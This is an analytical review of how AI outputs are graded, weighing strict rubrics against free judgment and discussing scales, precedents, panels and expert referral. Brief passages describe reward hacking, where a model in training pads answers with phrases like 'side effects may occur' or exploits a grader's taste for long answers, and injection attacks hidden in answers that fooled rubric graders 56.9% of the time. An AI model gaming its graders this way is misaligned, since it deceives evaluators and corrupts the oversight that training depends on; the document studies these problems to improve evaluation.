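Equal treatment is a separate argument for consistency, because it matters to the people whose work is graded. German examination law requires each examiner to apply the same standards to every script for a task. A company has a similar complaint if its model loses a point for something that wasn't penalized in a competitor's model. But equal standards don't have to be detailed rules. The law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it departs from the expected one, and it allows them to depart from their own point schemes. Someone still has to decide which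 differences matter, as with the maxim about like cases.

Strict rules also make individual grades easier to check. Anyone can count the words in a summary that failed for exceeding 100 words, whereas a 3 out of 5 for overall quality gives a critic little to check. Nagl considers this the main advantage of rubrics in law, because a student can contest the verdict on each criterion. The advantage is smaller for criteria that need interpretation. A model grader can quote the passage behind its verdict, but the quotation doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion. An evaluator can also check grades given by free judgment, but only by paying experts to regrade a sample.

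### Arguments for leaving graders room

The best-known weakness of rules is that their writers can't foresee every output. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole that served the customer better. An experienced person would probably recognise that the result was better. The evaluator could instead change the rule and regrade every affected output, which preserves equal treatment. But this works only if someone notices the problem, and a grader who can't depart from the rule has little reason to look for it.

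A rubric may be incomplete even for expected outputs. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model grader had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis for a professional exam. It gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three AI-written answers that the human committee had failed, with 8 to 37 points, because of fundamental legal errors. Perhaps a good rubric would list the errors that rule out a pass, but nobody tested whether such a rule would have changed the model's grades. Three answers are also too few to show how common the problem is.

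In another study in the review, JudgmentBench, lawyers graded answers that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers' pairwise comparisons gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores gave only 0.15. This is striking evidence that a detailed rubric can obscure a difference that experts see at once. However, the researchers created the levels by prompting a model, so every aspect of quality rose or fell together, which favours judging by overall impression. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers either. Real answers more often are better in one respect and worse in another, and pairwise comparisons alone wouldn't show whether even the best answer deserves a pass.

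Training raises a different problem, because it rewards a model for whatever earns points. If a medical rubric awards a point for mentioning side effects, the model can learn to add "side effects may occur" to every answer, which earns the point without helping the patient. In earlier work that Nagl cites, researchers optimised prompts to score well with a strict model grader, and the prompts became fitted to that grader's quirks. Prompts optimised against a lenient grader worked better with other graders.

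Replacing the rubric with free judgment won't necessarily stop a model from exploiting the grading, since the model can also learn that a particular grader likes long or confident answers. Rubrics don't protect against outright manipulation either. In tests on several rubric-based graders, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. With either approach, the experts who audit outputs from late in training should judge whether an output serves its purpose as well as whether it meets the criteria.

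### The trade in numbers

Suppose graders score outputs from 1 to 5. With free judgment, their errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 and no bias. A strict rule reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, but it also misgrades a share m of the outputs by 2 points. The mean squared error per output is then

free judgment: 0.8² = 0.64

strict rule: 0.2² + m × 2² = 0.04 + 4m

The two are equal when m is 15%. If the rule misgrades 10% of the outputs, its mean squared error is 0.44, so it is still the better choice for someone who needs individual grades.

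Free judgment is worse than the rule for a single output, but it can be more accurate for an average over 1,000 outputs. If all the outputs the rule misgrades get 2 points too many, the rule raises the average by 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 points, however many outputs there are. The errors of free judgment mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.8/√1,000, or about 0.025 points, which is about one-eighth of the rule's error.

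Free judgment can become the better choice at surprisingly small numbers of outputs:

| Share the rule misgrades, all in one direction | Mean squared error per output | Error in the average | Free judgment gives a better average above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | about 1,400 outputs |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 41 outputs |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 6 outputs |
| 15% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 1 output |

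The error in the rule's average depends on the direction of its mistakes. If half of the misgraded outputs get 2 points too many and half get 2 too few, the rule's errors cancel as well. The typical error in its average over 1,000 outputs is about 0.02 points, slightly less than under free judgment. A one-sided error also matters less when the evaluator only wants to know which of two models is better. If the rule overgrades 10% of both models' outputs, both averages rise by 0.2 points and the difference between them stays the same. If it overgrades 10% of one model's outputs and 2% of the other's, the first model gains an undeserved 0.16 points over the second.

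The calculation overstates the accuracy of free judgment because it treats every error as independent, when real graders are often consistently strict or lenient. Suppose these personal leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3, as part of the total of 0.8. If one person grades all 1,000 outputs, the typical error in the average is about 0.3 points, which is worse than under the rule. If ten people grade 100 outputs each, the error falls to about 0.1. Free judgment therefore needs many graders to produce a good average, because repeated runs of one grader keep the same leaning.

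An evaluator can also keep the strict rule and measure its bias. If experts correctly regrade a random 200 of the 1,000 outputs, the evaluator can subtract the average error they find from the overall average grade. This reduces the typical error in that average from 0.2 to about 0.04 points, but it doesn't change the individual grades.

That is a serious limitation in training, which uses the individual grades as rewards. Training also changes the outputs. If the model learns to produce more outputs of the kind the rule overgrades, a misgraded share of 10% can rise above 15%, the point at which the rule stops being the better choice.

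### How much detail a rubric needs

Most evaluators choose something between a strict rule and free judgment, usually a rubric with several criteria. There is good evidence that a rubric written for the specific task helps. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 graded German law exams. According to Nagl's review, its agreement with human grades on public law, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.58 with neither a grading scheme nor a sample solution to 0.91 with both. On criminal law, it rose from 0.31 to 0.60. The grading scheme contributed more than the sample solution. But the public-law result comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

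More detailed grading instructions don't always help further. On four American law exams with 205 student scripts, GPT-5's grades correlated at 0.78–0.93 with the professors' when it had their rubrics and at 0.66–0.80 when it didn't. Asking it to score each element separately didn't help. Dev and colleagues also found that a single prompt with the whole rubric did better than many weighted criteria. Graders tend to agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on criteria that allow partial credit. Nagl warns that this is partly because yes-or-no grades discard information, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the grades are better.

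*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tests whether graders need a checklist for every output. Eight model graders first judged each case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then applied one only where the ten verdicts varied enough, so graders kept their discretion except on cases they judged inconsistently.

Selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist method on 885 comparisons between two responses. On 250 outputs scored from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination. The second result may reflect the reference grades as much as the checklists, because the human experts' own scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, so the study doesn't show how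 well checklists written by experts would work. Selective use also withholds the checklist from a grader that is consistently wrong, even though the checklist might have corrected it.

### The choice of scale

A scale can also affect grades without changing the criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales. They then compared the students' average with the models' average, using the version of the intraclass correlation that penalises differences in strictness:

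| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale came first overall, but its lead over 0–100 was tiny. With 150 items, a correlation near 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, although using the same items on each scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The best scale also varied between benchmarks, each of which contributed only 25 items. These results only weakly support a general rule that graders should use 0–5.

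The study also doesn't show how many steps a scale should have, because graders could use fractions on all three scales. They could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. Reliability depended far more on the material being graded than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the six models' average had a reliability of 0.969 for sentence similarity but only 0.573 for summaries, where the students reached 0.930. Changing the scale is unlikely to fix a disagreement of that size about what makes a summary good.

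### Worked examples and precedents

A worked example shows a grader how to apply a criterion without making it a rigid rule. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested this on a question whose boundaries are unclear, whether an AI agent's message leaks private information or omits something important. Showing model graders how people had judged responses to the same prompt increased agreement between every pair of graders and brought the graders closer to the researchers' own labels. That check covered only 60 responses. Because the examples came from the same prompts, the graders may also have copied people's answers instead of learning a standard they could apply elsewhere. On SummaC, however, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that worked examples didn't make graders more self-consistent.

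Precedents take this idea further by letting past decisions guide new ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared precedents with written guidelines on two tasks: deciding whether to remove Reddit comments and rating the toxicity of social media posts. The procedure finds similar past cases, has the grader select those that apply, and derives the new decision from them. The aim was to match the judgments of five groups, three of them Reddit communities. For four of the five, precedents raised accuracy by 16–23 percentage points with human graders and by 21–33 points with model graders.

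These gains appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the decision. When graders looked at the precedents and then decided freely, there was no significant improvement. Graders whose decisions were bound by precedent still had discretion, but only to choose which precedents applied. The gains were probably also larger because the guidelines included little about each community's habits, so precedents may add less to a rubric that is already detailed.

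Consistency risks spreading a wrong precedent. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that approve or deny requests under a written policy, a task close to pass-or-fail grading. In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play. The policy guaranteed refunds only under two hours but allowed exceptions, and an update had removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when three similar past requests were marked as denied, and in all six when the researchers changed only those recorded decisions to approvals.

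Over 65 such close calls, changing the recorded decisions raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. The past cases were near-copies of the new request. When they were variants of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell to about 9 points. The facts of the past cases also had an effect, but in the opposite direction. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek was 26 points less likely to approve the new request after seeing past requests that clearly deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial. The new request may have looked weak next to the stronger ones.

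An evaluator who uses precedents should therefore have experts check the stored grades, especially for borderline outputs. Automatic checking is only a partial substitute. When Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before showing it, their main measure of the damage from wrong records fell by an estimated 31–50%, short of their 70% target. An additional analysis suggested that most of the damage from wrong records disappeared, but the checking model introduced its own errors.

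### Panels and referral to experts

On a panel, each grader can judge freely, and averaging their grades removes much of the variation. Nagl describes a 1968 study of 17 American law professors in which a single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The formula for averaged grades gives about 0.81 for a panel of three, a large improvement that some evaluators could afford.

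Averaging can also hide legitimate disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three examiners and 26 model graders on 15 Thai bar-exam essays. Nagl reports that the examiners' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit but only 0.36 overall. Where the regulation left the grade open, 22 of the 26 models gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the dissenting examiner's defensible view. A panel of such models would look unanimous on a question that qualified people had not settled. Keeping the individual human grades next to the average would at least show the disagreement.

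The remaining option is to apply the rule to ordinary outputs and refer the difficult ones to experts. Suppose the strict rule overgrades 10% of 1,000 outputs by 2 points. A flagging system sends 150 outputs to experts, including 80 of the 100 that the rule overgrades, and the experts grade them as precisely as the rule grades ordinary outputs. The error in the average falls from 0.2 to 0.04 points and the mean squared error per output falls from 0.44 to 0.12, while experts read only 15% of the outputs. If the system flags only 50 of the 100, the error in the average falls to just 0.1 points.

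Sending outputs to experts works only if the evaluator can find the ones that need expert review. The evaluator can look for grades that vary and give the grader a "not covered by the rubric" option, but neither method will catch an output that the grader confidently misjudges. Nagl recommends sending the examiner law answers that take an unforeseen route, but neither this proposal nor examiners' ability to correct a confident wrong grade has been tested. Studies suggest that human graders drift towards a grade they have already seen, so the experts should grade without seeing the earlier grade, as in an audit. They should also grade a random sample of unflagged outputs to show how many errors the flags miss. When an expert's decision exposes a gap in the rubric, the evaluator can add a criterion so that later outputs of that kind no longer need an expert, and regrade the earlier outputs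 it affects.
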